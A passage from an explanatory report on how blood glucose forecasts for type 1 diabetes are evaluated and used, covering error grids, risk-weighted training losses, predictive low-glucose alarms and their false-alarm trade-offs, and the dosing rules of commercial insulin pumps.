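Wolff and colleagues tested five methods on OhioT1DM: persistence, linear extrapolation, a physiological model, and two versions of ridge regression. One version used an ordinary loss function (the quantity a model minimises in training), and the other used a loss that emphasised rare but clinically critical values. The data-driven model with the lowest RMSE predicted events poorly, and the version with the custom loss predicted them better. The team acknowledges that the composite score still needs clinical validation. Two models with different weaknesses can also get the same total score, so the three components need to be reported separately.

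### Error grids

An error grid is a chart with actual glucose on one axis and the measured or predicted value on the other. Its zones reflect the harm that could result if someone based treatment on the wrong value. William Clarke and colleagues published the best-known grid in 1987 to assess the devices people use to test their own blood glucose. Joan Parkes and colleagues published another in 2000 that drew on a survey of 100 endocrinologists, according to *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*. The wording for Parkes zones B to E below follows *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*.

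| Zone | Clarke grid | Clarke example (actual, forecast) | Parkes grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the actual value, or both values at or below 70 mg/dL | 200, 230 | No effect on treatment |
| B | More than 20% off, but would not lead to inappropriate treatment | 200, 150 | Changes treatment, with little or no effect on the outcome |
| C | Would lead to unnecessary treatment | 150, 270 | Changes treatment and is likely to affect the outcome |
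| D | A dangerous failure to detect low or high glucose | 60, 90 | Changes treatment, with possible significant risk |
| E | Confuses low glucose with high, or high with low | 60, 190 | Changes treatment, with possibly dangerous consequences |

The two grids can classify the same error differently. A forecast of 90 when glucose falls to 60 is in zone D of the Clarke grid but zone B of the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes.

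In 2024 the Diabetes Technology Society published an error grid for both finger-stick meters and CGMs. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues) describes how 89 experts smoothed the borders of an earlier grid and settled on five zones. Zone A is clinically safe, and the risk rises from B through E. A separate matrix with five risk categories compares the trend a CGM displays with the actual trend.

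### What the grids miss in a forecast

All three grids were designed for measurements of current glucose. A person whose glucose measures 60 needs sugar at once, but a forecast of 60 while glucose is still 110 leaves time for other responses, such as pausing the pump. If the person responds and glucose stays at 110, the forecast is scored as a 45% error and falls in zone B of the Clarke grid, even though the warning was useful.

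The grids also score each forecast separately. If glucose holds steady at 105 mg/dL and three successive forecasts are 95, 115 and 95, each falls in Clarke zone A, but together they imply swings of 20 mg/dL in five minutes.

Even a forecast in zone A can be too inaccurate for dosing. In the first section's worked example, the dose for a reading of 200 mg/dL was 2 units. A forecast of 230, still in zone A, would raise it to 2.6 units, enough to bring glucose down to 70 instead of the target of 100.

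In *Evaluating Prediction of Continuous Clinical Values*, Hripcsak and Albers (2022) checked how well common scores reflect the effect of forecast errors on treatment. They ran four glucose models on records from nine intensive-care patients, then applied a hospital insulin guideline to both the forecasts and the measured values. RMSE and Parkes scores agreed fairly well with each other but less well with the difference in treatment. One patient had an RMSE of 31 mg/dL and a maximum difference in insulin rate of 4.5 units an hour, while another had an RMSE of 64 mg/dL and a maximum difference of 4 units an hour. The sample was very small and none of the patients had type 1 diabetes, so the study gives reason for caution about the scores but can't show how badly they perform in closed loops.

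Three other scores address some of these problems:

- **Continuous glucose error grid analysis (CG-EGA)** has one grid for glucose values and another for rates of change. *Model Fusion to Enhance the Clinical Acceptability of Long-Term Glucose Predictions* (2020) calculates the predicted rate from the difference between two consecutive forecasts, so erratic forecasts score badly. The two grids together classify each forecast as accurate, a benign error or erroneous, and researchers often report the shares separately for low, normal and high glucose.
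- **Prediction error grid analysis (PRED-EGA)** is a version designed for forecasts. It also scores both values and rates of change.
- **Glucose-specific RMSE** multiplies each squared error by a penalty modelled on the Clarke grid. The penalty is larger when a forecast is too high during a low or too low during a high. If the penalty doubles the squared error, a miss of 30 mg/dL counts as much as an ordinary miss of 42.

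All three still compare a forecast with what happened under the insulin doses the person received, so they cannot show whether the forecast would have been right for a different dose.

### A worked case: SSMCGM-Stream

Isaac and Patel (2026), in *SSMCGM-Stream*, report a high error-grid score for a model that misses many lows. The model updates a compact internal summary of a person's history with every new reading. They developed it on about four weeks of records per person from T1DEXI, a study of exercise in type 1 diabetes, and tested it on 73 people who were not in the training data.

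At 30 minutes, 98.2% of its forecasts were in Clarke zones A and B, 1.75% were in zone D, and almost none were in zones C and E. But people in the study spent only 3.1% of their time below 70 mg/dL, so a model that missed every low and was perfect the rest of the time could still place about 97% of its forecasts in zones A and B. On the Diabetes Technology Society grid, even the persistence forecast in *MetaboNet-Bench* had 98.6% in zones A and B at 30 minutes, according to Jeffries and colleagues.

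The grid score for SSMCGM-Stream uses its median forecast, the value that glucose has an equal predicted chance of ending up above or below. This forecast identified only 19% of lows at 30 minutes and 3% at 60. The median drops below 70 only when the predicted probability of a low is at least 50%. In the example of 100 similar moments, the median would be 100, even further from the possible low than the mean.

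Lows make up about 3% of readings, and the forecasts missed 81% of them, so roughly 2.5% of all forecasts were missed lows. Zone D contained only 1.75% of forecasts, some of which may have been missed highs. The remaining missed lows must be almost entirely in zones A and B. For example, a forecast of 78 when glucose falls to 66 is 18% too high, so it counts as zone A.

The model detects lows much better when it uses a more cautious forecast, the level it gives glucose a 10% chance of falling below. At a setting that correctly leaves 95% of non-low moments unflagged (95% specificity), this forecast detected about 74% of lows 30 minutes ahead, but most of its alarms were false. The 98.2% figure comes from a different output of the same model.

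At 60 minutes, the cautious forecast predicted 39% of lows, while 96.6% of median forecasts were still in Clarke zones A and B.

### Training on clinical risk

Developers can also make dangerous errors count for more in training. In *A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting*, Passant and Corradini (2026) weighted each error by its CG-EGA class and by whether glucose was low, normal or high. They trained the same transformer to forecast the next two hours, once with ordinary RMSE and once with the weighted version, using records from REPLACE-BG, a trial in adults with type 1 diabetes.

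| Actual glucose | RMSE, ordinary loss | RMSE, weighted loss | Erroneous forecasts, ordinary loss | Erroneous forecasts, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8 mg/dL | 29.8 mg/dL | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Normal | 31.8 mg/dL | 33.8 mg/dL | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| High | 44.9 mg/dL | 52.3 mg/dL | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The weighted model was clearly better in the low range and less accurate elsewhere. Its error at high glucose rose by 7.4 mg/dL, but the share of erroneous forecasts there did not change, so CG-EGA alone would have shown little of this loss of accuracy. If the extra error came from forecasts that were too low, a controller using them would give too little insulin for high glucose, though the same bias might be acceptable in a warning system.

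*Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (2020) took the trade-off much further. On records from six people in OhioT1DM, an ordinary LSTM had a 30-minute RMSE of 20.5 mg/dL, and 58% of its forecasts during lows were erroneous. With a loss that ignored errors too small to matter clinically, only 8% were erroneous, but the RMSE rose to 47.7 mg/dL. By another measure of average error, this version was more than twice as bad as persistence, yet it had the best overall CG-EGA result of any model tested.

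A compromise version had an RMSE of 23.5 mg/dL, and 36% of its forecasts during lows were erroneous. Its average error was about the same as that of persistence, so it lost nearly all of the LSTM's advantage in accuracy.

Even a clinical score can hide a serious problem when researchers average it over the whole day. In the same study, a different loss function penalised errors in the predicted rate of change. With it, the share of accurate forecasts across all glucose levels rose from 80% to 87%, but the share of erroneous forecasts during lows rose from 58% to 71%.

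Weighting also cannot supply missing information. In the paediatric study mentioned earlier, most of the clinically unsafe forecasts coincided with sudden, sharp drops in glucose that the available data did not explain. A weighted loss can lower a model's forecasts before such drops, but it also lowers them at many similar moments when no drop follows.

### Lower forecast error, worse doses

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that choosing a model by RMSE can lead to the wrong one for dosing. It compares an LSTM with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source closed-loop system. Loop's forecaster uses preset rules that treat the effects of insulin and carbohydrate separately.

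The team simulated 100 days for each of ten virtual adults who took standard meal doses, with realistic errors of up to 20% in either direction in their carbohydrate estimates. They trained a separate LSTM for each person on 70 of those days and tested it on the last 15. The LSTM scored much better by the usual standard.

The team then used each forecaster to help choose meal doses. After every meal, a simple controller drew 50 possible doses at random, obtained a four-hour forecast for each and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. Because the patients were simulated, the team could also calculate what the rejected doses would have done. The glucose results in the table are medians across the virtual patients.

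| Measure | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, standard doses | 11.6 mg/dL | 18.5 mg/dL |
| RMSE at 30 minutes, candidate doses | 20.7 mg/dL | 24.0 mg/dL |
| RMSE at four hours, candidate doses | 54.1 mg/dL | 49.9 mg/dL |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 17.4% | 10.1% |

The LSTM was still more accurate at 30 minutes when the doses varied, so it would have scored better even in a 30-minute test with unfamiliar doses. It was less accurate at four hours, by which time most of the insulin has acted. With the LSTM, the virtual patients spent more time both above and below range, and their time below 70 exceeded the recommended limit of 4%.

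The LSTM's four-hour error was 22.7 mg/dL for combinations of food and insulin like those in its training data, but 62.8 for other combinations. Loop's error was about 50 in both cases. For a record with insulin and no food, the LSTM tended to predict that glucose would rise. A controller using such a forecast could choose a larger dose because the forecast wrongly shows that it carries less risk of a low.

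The experiment involved no real patients and used one controller, which chose only meal doses and left basal insulin fixed. Lee and colleagues do not claim that rule-based forecasters are better in general. They expect machine-learning models to do better eventually if developers train them to predict the separate effects of food and insulin. They also suggest that the problem may be smaller in models trained on closed-loop records, where insulin follows carbohydrate less closely.

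## Warning people of low glucose 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead

Predicting a low to warn someone is simpler than forecasting glucose to help choose a dose, because it doesn't require predicting what a different dose would do. The forecast only has to show, early enough for someone to act, that glucose is heading below 70 mg/dL. But the warning only helps if someone responds, and they may be driving, busy or asleep. People also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong.

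### From forecast to alarm

Namazi and Shakeri set out each step of the alarm they tested:

1. Every five minutes, the model forecasts glucose for each five-minute step of the next hour.
2. The software compares the lowest forecast with a cutoff and sounds an alarm if it is below that. The cutoff can be higher or lower than 70 mg/dL.
3. After an alarm, the software stays silent for at least 60 minutes.
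4. A low episode starts with the first of three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL and ends after three consecutive readings at or above it.
5. An alarm is correct if an episode starts within the next 60 minutes. Each alarm can count for only one episode. An alarm with no episode to match is false.

Suppose the cutoff is 85 mg/dL and the lowest forecast at 14:00 is 82, so the alarm sounds. If glucose falls below 70 at 14:25 and stays there for three readings, the alarm was correct and its lead time was 25 minutes. If the episode starts at 15:10 instead, the 14:00 alarm is false, and the software can sound a new one before the episode only at the 15:00 and 15:05 readings.

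Recall is the share of low episodes that had a warning at least a given number of minutes ahead. If the requirement is 15 minutes, a warning that comes 10 minutes before the episode doesn't count towards recall, but it isn't a false alarm either. The usual measure of nuisance is the number of false alarms per person per day.

Lead time is usually much shorter than the prediction horizon. A model that forecasts an hour ahead may not predict a low until ten minutes before it starts.

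### Choosing the cutoff

A higher cutoff catches more lows and catches them earlier, but also produces more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on the forecast error, which grows with the horizon.

A forecast of 90 mg/dL implies a greater risk of low glucose at 60 minutes than at 30, because errors grow with the horizon. If errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, about the best 30-minute error in *MetaboNet-Bench*, the chance that glucose will be below 70 mg/dL is 16%. With a standard deviation of 33 mg/dL, about the best 60-minute error, the chance is 27%.

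If a user wants an alarm whenever the chance of a low is at least 25%, it should sound when the 30-minute forecast is about 83 mg/dL or lower. For the 60-minute forecast, the cutoff should be about 92 mg/dL, a level that many people pass through several times a day without going low.

An early experiment with automatic pump suspension shows the same trade-off. The system used five forecasting methods and stopped the pump when enough of them predicted a low. According to the review *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms*, it prevented 84% of night lows when two methods had to agree, but only 60% when three had to. Requiring a third method to agree was meant to reduce false alarms.

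### Why most alarms can be false

Because lows are rare, most of an alert's warnings can be false even when the alert is very accurate. *Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App* (Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues, 2024) reports that Roche's 30-minute alert flags 95.2% of coming lows (its sensitivity) and leaves 98.9% of safe moments unflagged (its specificity). Suppose both figures apply to every five-minute reading.

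| | One low a day | One low a week |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in the half hour before a low | 6 | 6 |
| Other readings | 282 | 2,010 |
| Correct flags | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| False flags | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 21% |

The alert is equally good in both columns. The second person simply has more safe readings for it to get wrong.

A silent period reduces the number of alarms but can make this ratio worse. All the correct flags come just before one low, so they merge into a single alarm. If the false flags are spread over the week, most of them remain separate alarms.

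Small differences in specificity therefore matter a great deal. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an AI-driven blood glucose prediction system for pilots*, report a sensitivity of 92.5%, close to that of Roche's alert, but a specificity of 89.7%. If specificity means the same thing in both papers, their system would wrongly flag about nine times as many safe readings. (They tested it on 60 healthy men in simulated flights, not on people with diabetes.)

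Accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, can hide missed lows just as error-grid scores do. Roche's alert had an accuracy of 98.9%, but the published figures imply that a model giving no warnings would have scored more than 97%.

### What a person can do with the time

Fast-acting sugar takes about 15 minutes to work, which sets a rough minimum for a useful warning.

| Lead time | Awake | Asleep |
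|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Take sugar at once. Glucose may still fall below 70 before it works. | Even someone who wakes at the first alarm will probably go low, though sugar can keep the low short and mild. |
| 20 minutes | Take sugar, which should have time to work. | This is enough only if the person wakes and eats straight away. |
| 30 minutes | Wait for another reading or two before deciding whether to eat. | There is time for a second alarm, or for a parent or partner to respond. |
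| 60 minutes | Eat ordinary food, delay exercise or reduce the next dose. | The alarm may wake someone for a low that never comes. |

The sensor's delay shortens the warning time. If the sensor runs ten minutes behind, a warning 20 minutes before the recorded low comes only ten minutes before the real one. Roche's 30-minute alert had a mean lead time of 16.2 minutes, so the same delay might leave about six minutes.

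Pausing the pump raises glucose much more slowly than eating does. With the background rate, correction factor and action curve from the first section, an hour's pause raises glucose by only about 3 mg/dL by the end of that hour, and by about 16 mg/dL an hour later. Even an hour's warning is therefore too short for a pause alone to prevent most lows.

Many people also sleep through alarms. In an early study of 40 people who wore a GlucoWatch, a wrist-worn glucose monitor, 71% did not respond to its alarms during the night, according to the same review of prediction algorithms.

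A bedtime forecast avoids having to wake anyone. A simple rule can help even without a model. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes a study from before CGMs in which people ate some carbohydrate at bedtime if their glucose was under 120 mg/dL. Lows occurred in 13% of the control group and in none of those who followed the rule. The review also describes a later model, trained on 22,804 nights of pump records, that predicted night lows with 94% sensitivity and 72% specificity. Its developers checked it on only ten people over four weeks.

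### Dexcom and MiniMed

Dexcom introduced its predictive alert, Urgent Low Soon, with the G6 sensor in 2018. The alert is on by default and sounds when the software predicts a reading of 55 mg/dL or lower within 20 minutes. It then blocks the ordinary low-glucose alert for 30 minutes. Because 55 mg/dL is so far below 70 mg/dL, the alert does not sound for many milder lows, which keeps the number of alarms down.

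*Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance with a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System's Predictive Low Glucose Alert* (Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,424 people's last 30 days on the older G5 sensor with their first 30 days on the G6. All the researchers worked for Dexcom. The table converts the paper's percentages into average minutes a day.

| Ordinary alert set at | Below 54 mg/dL, G5 | Below 54 mg/dL, G6 | Below 70 mg/dL, G5 | Below 70 mg/dL, G6 | Urgent Low Soon alerts a day |
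|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mg/dL (658 people) | 14 | 9 | 53 | 43 | 0.9 |
| 80 mg/dL (766 people) | 9 | 6 | 33 | 29 | 0.6 |

Time above 250 mg/dL also fell, so people don't seem to have avoided lows by overeating. More than 97% of G6 users kept the alert on.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and people changed sensors when they gained the alert. Puhr and colleagues describe the two sensors as comparably accurate, but a small difference in their low-glucose readings could change the recorded time below 54 even if actual glucose stayed the same. The study also left out people who turned the alert off, and its participants were early adopters, who may be unusually attentive.

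An ordinary alert set above 70 mg/dL, such as at 80, is a crude forecast that falling glucose will keep falling. In an earlier trial that Puhr and colleagues cite, an alert at 80 mg/dL reduced the number of lows at or below 65 by 44% compared with no alert, and a predictive alert needs to improve on that reduction.

Medtronic's 640G pump used a 30-minute forecast, mainly to suspend insulin automatically. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review covering children and adolescents, the pump acts when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the user's low limit and the 30-minute forecast is no more than 20 mg/dL above that limit. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, it would act at a reading of 125 and a forecast of 78. The 20 mg/dL margin is about the size of a typical 30-minute forecast error.

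### Roche's three forecasts

Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app makes three forecasts. Low Glucose Predict warns of a high risk of low glucose within 30 minutes. Glucose Predict plots predicted glucose for the next two hours with a confidence interval. Night Low Predict estimates the chance of a low over seven hours of the night and classes it as normal (below 30%), high (30% to 60%) or very high (above 60%). Roche has since obtained a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, for use of the SmartGuide sensor with its mySugr app, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Roche secures CE mark for Accu-Chek SmartGuide CGM with mySugr app integration*.

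Herrero and colleagues, who worked for Roche and IBM, tested all three forecasts on records from 306 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. For the two-hour forecast, 99.8% of points fell in zones A and B of the Parkes grid at 30 minutes and 96.3% at 120 minutes. Such scores can hide most missed lows, as the previous section showed. The night forecast had a specificity of 91.6% but a sensitivity of 55.3%, so it missed nearly half of the nights with a low.

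Those figures and the forecast's accuracy of 86.5% imply that about 14% of the test nights included a low. In 100 such nights, the forecast would warn of about eight lows, miss six and give seven false warnings. For someone who goes low on only one night in 30, fewer than one warning in five would be correct.

*Control of nocturnal hypoglycemia by CGM-based AI-enabled nocturnal hypoglycemia prediction* (Roche Diabetes Care, 2026) summarises a study in which Bogaarts and colleagues compared nights at home with and without a forecast among 249 users. On nights with a forecast, the odds of a low were 20% smaller (95% interval 5% to 34%) and the odds of a low under 54 mg/dL were 31% smaller. The odds of high glucose did not clearly change, although one might expect the app to encourage bedtime snacks.

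Reducing the odds of a low by 20% reduces the number of lows by slightly less than 20%. If 14 nights in 100 would otherwise include a low, the number falls to between 11 and 12.

The study can't prove that the algorithm lowers the odds of low glucose at night, although Roche, which employs Bogaarts, presents the result as proof. The study covered 8,158 nights but was observational, as The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* points out. People who check a forecast at bedtime may also be more careful that evening about food and insulin. The researchers did not record what users did after a warning, so they could not check whether a snack or a smaller dose explained the difference.

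A second Herrero study (2026) tested the three forecasts together on digital twins, simulation models fitted to individual people. Eight of its first ten authors also wrote the 2024 paper on the app's accuracy, which lists only Roche companies and IBM as affiliations. Roche Diabetes Care's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026) summarises the results. The team built 204 twins from almost 30,000 days of REPLACE-BG trial records. In the control group, simulated users followed standard guidelines with an ordinary CGM. In the other groups, they also responded to the forecasts, with some randomness in their behaviour, and ate a set amount of fast carbohydrate after a 30-minute warning.

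| Simulated group | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CGM | 4.0% | 151.6 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 5 g of carbohydrate | 2.1% | 149.1 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 10 g of carbohydrate | 1.1% | 153.4 mg/dL |
| Forecasts, 15 g of carbohydrate | 0.8% | 159.6 mg/dL |

The researchers preferred 10 g because increasing it to 15 g prevented few additional lows but raised mean glucose by 6 mg/dL. With 10 g, time in range rose by 3.6 percentage points and low-glucose alarms fell by 67%. If the alarm count excludes the predictive warnings, total interruptions fell by less than 67%.

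*Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App Via Digital Twin*, a smaller and earlier simulation, tested each forecast separately on 20 twins. The 30-minute warning, followed by 15 g of fast carbohydrate, reduced low glucose the most, cutting time below 70 from 4.2% to 0.46%. The two-hour forecast, which prompted earlier correction doses, reduced high glucose but slightly increased time below 70. The night forecast, followed by 30 g of slow carbohydrate, cut overnight time below 70 from 5.6% to 3.8%, but it raised time above 180 from 18.1% to 20.7% and slightly reduced overnight time in range.

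The simulations suggest that a short-range warning could be very effective if people respond to it. They can't show how often people will respond after months of false alarms, because the researchers had to assume how users behave. In the 2026 study, the researchers call for a clinical trial.

### Warnings at two false alarms a day

Namazi and Shakeri made the most detailed comparison of alarms from different models. They used records from four trials of closed-loop systems. Participants used Control-IQ in DCLP3, DCLP5 and PEDAP, and the iLet in IOBP2. For each trial, they trained models on 70% of the participants, set the alarm cutoff on another 10% and tested the alarms on the remaining 20%.

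They aimed for two false alarms per person per day and required at least 15 minutes' warning. Because they fixed the cutoffs before the test, the actual false-alarm rates varied from 1.9 to 2.8 a day. They also looked separately at episodes that started within 30 minutes after a bolus. The recall figures below are averages of their results for eight trained models.

| Trial and ages | People tested | Recall, all lows | Recall, soon after a bolus | Recall, other lows | Episodes soon after a bolus |
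|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3, 14 to 71 | 24 | 87% | 72% | 88% | 32 |
| DCLP5, 6 to 13 | 20 | 53% | 30% | 57% | 305 |
| PEDAP, 2 to 5 | 21 | 41% | 23% | 45% | 424 |
| IOBP2, 6 to 79 | 67 | 80% | 73% | 81% | 113 |

Across all models and trials, mean recall was 49.5% for lows soon after a bolus and 67.6% for other lows.

Results differ more between age groups than between the two kinds of low. In the youngest children, even the best model gave 15 minutes' warning of only half of all episodes. The alarms usually sounded, but late. The next table shows how recall changes for AttenGluco, one of the more accurate forecasters, as the required warning gets longer.

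| Minimum warning | DCLP3 | DCLP5 | PEDAP | IOBP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 97% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 89% | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 75% | 43% | 30% | 65% |
| 30 minutes | 51% | 23% | 15% | 42% |
| 45 minutes | 24% | 9% | 5% | 19% |

The alarm looks nearly perfect when a warning has to come at least five minutes before the low, but sugar takes longer than that to work. All of these alarms used forecasts for the whole next hour, yet in the youngest children only about one low in seven came with half an hour's warning. Young children's glucose changes faster, as their larger persistence errors showed, and a parent has to notice the alarm before anyone can treat the low.

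All eight models had lower recall after a bolus in all four trials. In 19 of these 32 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The comparisons are not independent, because the models were tested on the same patients and episodes. The evidence is strongest in the two trials in children. For one model, recall was about 30 percentage points lower after a bolus in both of these trials, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

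In DCLP3, only 11 people had any lows soon after a bolus, so the 72% is very uncertain. For one model, the interval ran from 47% to 90%. IOBP2 is hard to compare with the others because the iLet gives frequent small boluses automatically, so a low "soon after a bolus" may have little to do with a meal or a large correction.

The bolus probably did not cause most of these lows, since only about 6% of a dose has acted after 30 minutes. Earlier insulin is a likelier cause, and some people may have dosed for a meal when their glucose was already falling. Whatever the cause, a person who has just taken insulin for a meal can't assume the alarm will give them enough time.

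A persistence forecast assumes that glucose will stay at its current reading, so with an adjustable cutoff it is the same as an ordinary alarm on that reading. Its recall is the baseline for measuring what forecasting models add. Persistence gave 15 minutes' warning of 75% of lows in DCLP3, 43% in DCLP5, 30% in PEDAP and 67% in IOBP2. The best model in each trial raised recall by 17 to 20 percentage points at a similar false-alarm rate. This gain is worthwhile, though an ordinary alarm already provides much of the benefit.

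DLinear, a linear model, gave the best alarm in both DCLP3 and IOBP2, although it has no use in choosing a dose because its glucose forecast does not depend on insulin. In IOBP2, its average 60-minute error was larger than a recurrent network's (26.4 against 24.1 mg/dL), but its recall was higher (86% against 79%).

All of these records came from people using closed loops, which probably made the alarms look worse than they would for people not using them. The pump had already acted to prevent each low, so the lows that were easiest to predict may never have happened. When the pump or the user prevented a predicted low, the scoring counted the alarm as false.

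### Alarm fatigue

Two false alarms a day add up to more than 700 a year. People in DCLP3 had a low about every two and a half days, which makes roughly six false alarms for every low. The youngest children had about one low a day, which makes two false alarms for every low.

People who hear many unnecessary alarms respond more slowly or turn the alarms off, a problem called alarm fatigue. Puhr and colleagues cite inaccurate alerts as a main reason why people stop using a CGM. They found that more than 97% of users kept Urgent Low Soon switched on, which suggests that people will accept a predictive alert that sounds less than once a day, though it doesn't show whether they act on it.

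An alarm that catches more lows can prevent fewer of them if frequent false alarms lead the user to ignore its warnings. Suppose a strict alarm catches 60% of lows and the user acts on 80% of its warnings. The user then has a chance to prevent 48% of lows. If a more sensitive alarm catches 84% of lows, but the user is tired of false alarms and acts on only half of its warnings, the user has a chance to prevent 42%.

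There is little direct evidence on how responding to alerts affects outcomes. MiniMed (2026) reported in October that people who responded more often to alerts from Smart MDI, its system for people who inject insulin, had better glucose results. But people who respond more often may also take better care of their diabetes in other ways.

### The case for longer warnings

Despite the extra false alarms, a longer warning can be worth having if the response is cheap. A simple rule is to act when

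chance of a low > cost of acting ÷ harm avoided.

If a snack always prevents a night low, and avoiding a low is worth ten unnecessary snacks, then a 10% chance of a low is enough to justify a snack. Under the same assumption, Roche's 30% threshold for a high-risk night would suit someone who thinks avoiding a low is worth just over three unnecessary snacks.

The harm from a false warning depends on what people do in response. At 60 minutes, a forecast of 90 mg/dL with an error of 33 mg/dL means a 27% chance of a low. Eating 15 g of sugar every time would be unnecessary in almost three cases out of four and would often push glucose too high, but checking the reading again before driving or starting a run takes almost no effort. Such a forecast can appear on a screen without an alarm, so a wrong one doesn't interrupt anyone.

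Longer warnings matter most for people who can't treat a low quickly, such as a young child whose parent is in another room or an adult who no longer feels the early symptoms. A missed low is also most dangerous for them, so they may reasonably accept more false alarms than others. Waking them several times a night would still be a heavy burden, and in the four closed-loop trials only 13% to 20% of lows started between midnight and 6 a.m., although those hours make up a quarter of the day. For most people, a forecast at bedtime and a loud alarm for an imminent low are probably more useful than hour-ahead alarms throughout the night.

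## How controllers turn a forecast into an insulin dose

A low-glucose alert leaves the response to the user. A controller changes the insulin itself, and the simplest controllers can only switch it off.

### Stopping insulin before a low

The earliest automatic pumps reacted to lows that had already begun. Their low-glucose suspend feature stops basal insulin when the sensor reading reaches a set threshold, and keeps it off for up to two hours if the user ignores the alarm. Predictive low-glucose suspend uses a forecast to stop insulin earlier. Tandem's Basal-IQ stops insulin if it predicts that glucose will reach 80 mg/dL or lower within 30 minutes, or if the reading is already at or below 70 mg/dL, according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement.

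A pump can pause insulin on weaker evidence than would justify an alarm, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. With the previous section's 30-minute error of 20 mg/dL, a forecast of 80 mg/dL means about a 31% chance of a reading below 70, so most pauses at that forecast would be unnecessary. At the basal rate and correction factor used earlier, a half-hour pause leaves glucose about 25 mg/dL higher some hours later, without waking anyone.

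*Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* reports a test in which researchers induced low glucose in three ways and compared how low glucose fell when predictive suspension was off and when it was on.

| How the researchers provoked the low | People whose pump suspended | Lowest glucose, feature off | Lowest glucose, feature on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 9 | 61 mg/dL | 63 mg/dL |
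| Insulin bolus | 27 | 60 mg/dL | 67 mg/dL |
| Raised overnight basal rate | 6 | 49 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL |

Suspension worked best against the raised basal rate, where it stopped the insulin that was causing the low, though only six people took part. After a bolus, suspension made the low shallower (p = 0.003) but did not usually prevent it, because the bolus was already under the skin. The difference with exercise was small enough to be due to chance.

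*Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of reactive or predictive insulin suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in all. Manufacturers funded five and gave in-kind support to another three. Medtronic's reactive version reduced low glucose but slightly increased high glucose, according to *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*. The Italian statement warns that this can happen when a person eats sugar to treat a low while the pump is still suspended, because the sugar and the suspension both make glucose rebound.

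### Control-IQ

Suspending insulin does not lower high glucose. Tandem's Control-IQ, the successor to Basal-IQ, can also add insulin. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and applies the following rules, which Tandem published in its launch announcement (Business Wire, 2020).

| Glucose forecast for 30 minutes ahead | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 mg/dL | Reduces basal insulin |
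| 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | Keeps the user's programmed basal rate |
| Above 160 mg/dL | Increases basal insulin |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Also gives 60% of the correction dose needed to reach 110 mg/dL, at most once an hour |

A 2019 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision memorandum, reproduced by Innolitics (2019), confirms the 30-minute forecast, the five-minute basal adjustments and the target range of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL. The range narrows to 112.5 to 120 mg/dL in sleep mode and rises to 140 to 160 mg/dL in exercise mode. The 70 and 180 mg/dL limits and the 60% figure come from Tandem's announcement.

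According to the memorandum, when users request a correction themselves, the bolus calculator fills in the current sensor reading and ignores the trend. A user at 190 mg/dL and falling therefore gets the same suggested dose as one at 190 mg/dL and rising, unless they change it.

The current version is Control-IQ+. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that an update to it was cleared on 24 April 2026. The FDA record cites a trial number that *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* identifies as CIRCUIT, a trial of closed-loop delivery in pregnancy. The record lists no dosing thresholds, so it doesn't show whether Control-IQ+ still uses the 2020 numbers. The table describes the original system and may not apply to Control-IQ+.

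Control-IQ relies on the basal rates and correction factor that the user or clinician has programmed, and Royston and colleagues note that it has no adaptive learning. An outdated correction factor distorts every correction until someone changes it.

### Model predictive control

Royston and colleagues class Control-IQ as based on model predictive control (MPC), although its published rules look more like a table of thresholds. In its textbook form, MPC has no thresholds. Every few minutes the controller:

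1. estimates the present state, including insulin that has yet to act;
2. forecasts glucose under many possible dosing plans;
3. gives each plan a cost;
4. delivers the first step of the cheapest plan and discards the rest.

At the next reading it starts again. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* stresses that MPC is a family of algorithms, each built around its designers' goals. A typical cost function is

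cost = sum of (forecast − target)² + λ × sum of (dose − basal dose)².

The first sum runs over the forecast and penalises glucose away from the target. The second runs over the planned doses and penalises large departures from the usual basal rate, with λ setting its weight. Designers often penalise glucose below the target more heavily than glucose the same distance above it. The plan must also satisfy constraints. No dose can be negative, and a maximum usually applies to each dose or to the total insulin on board.

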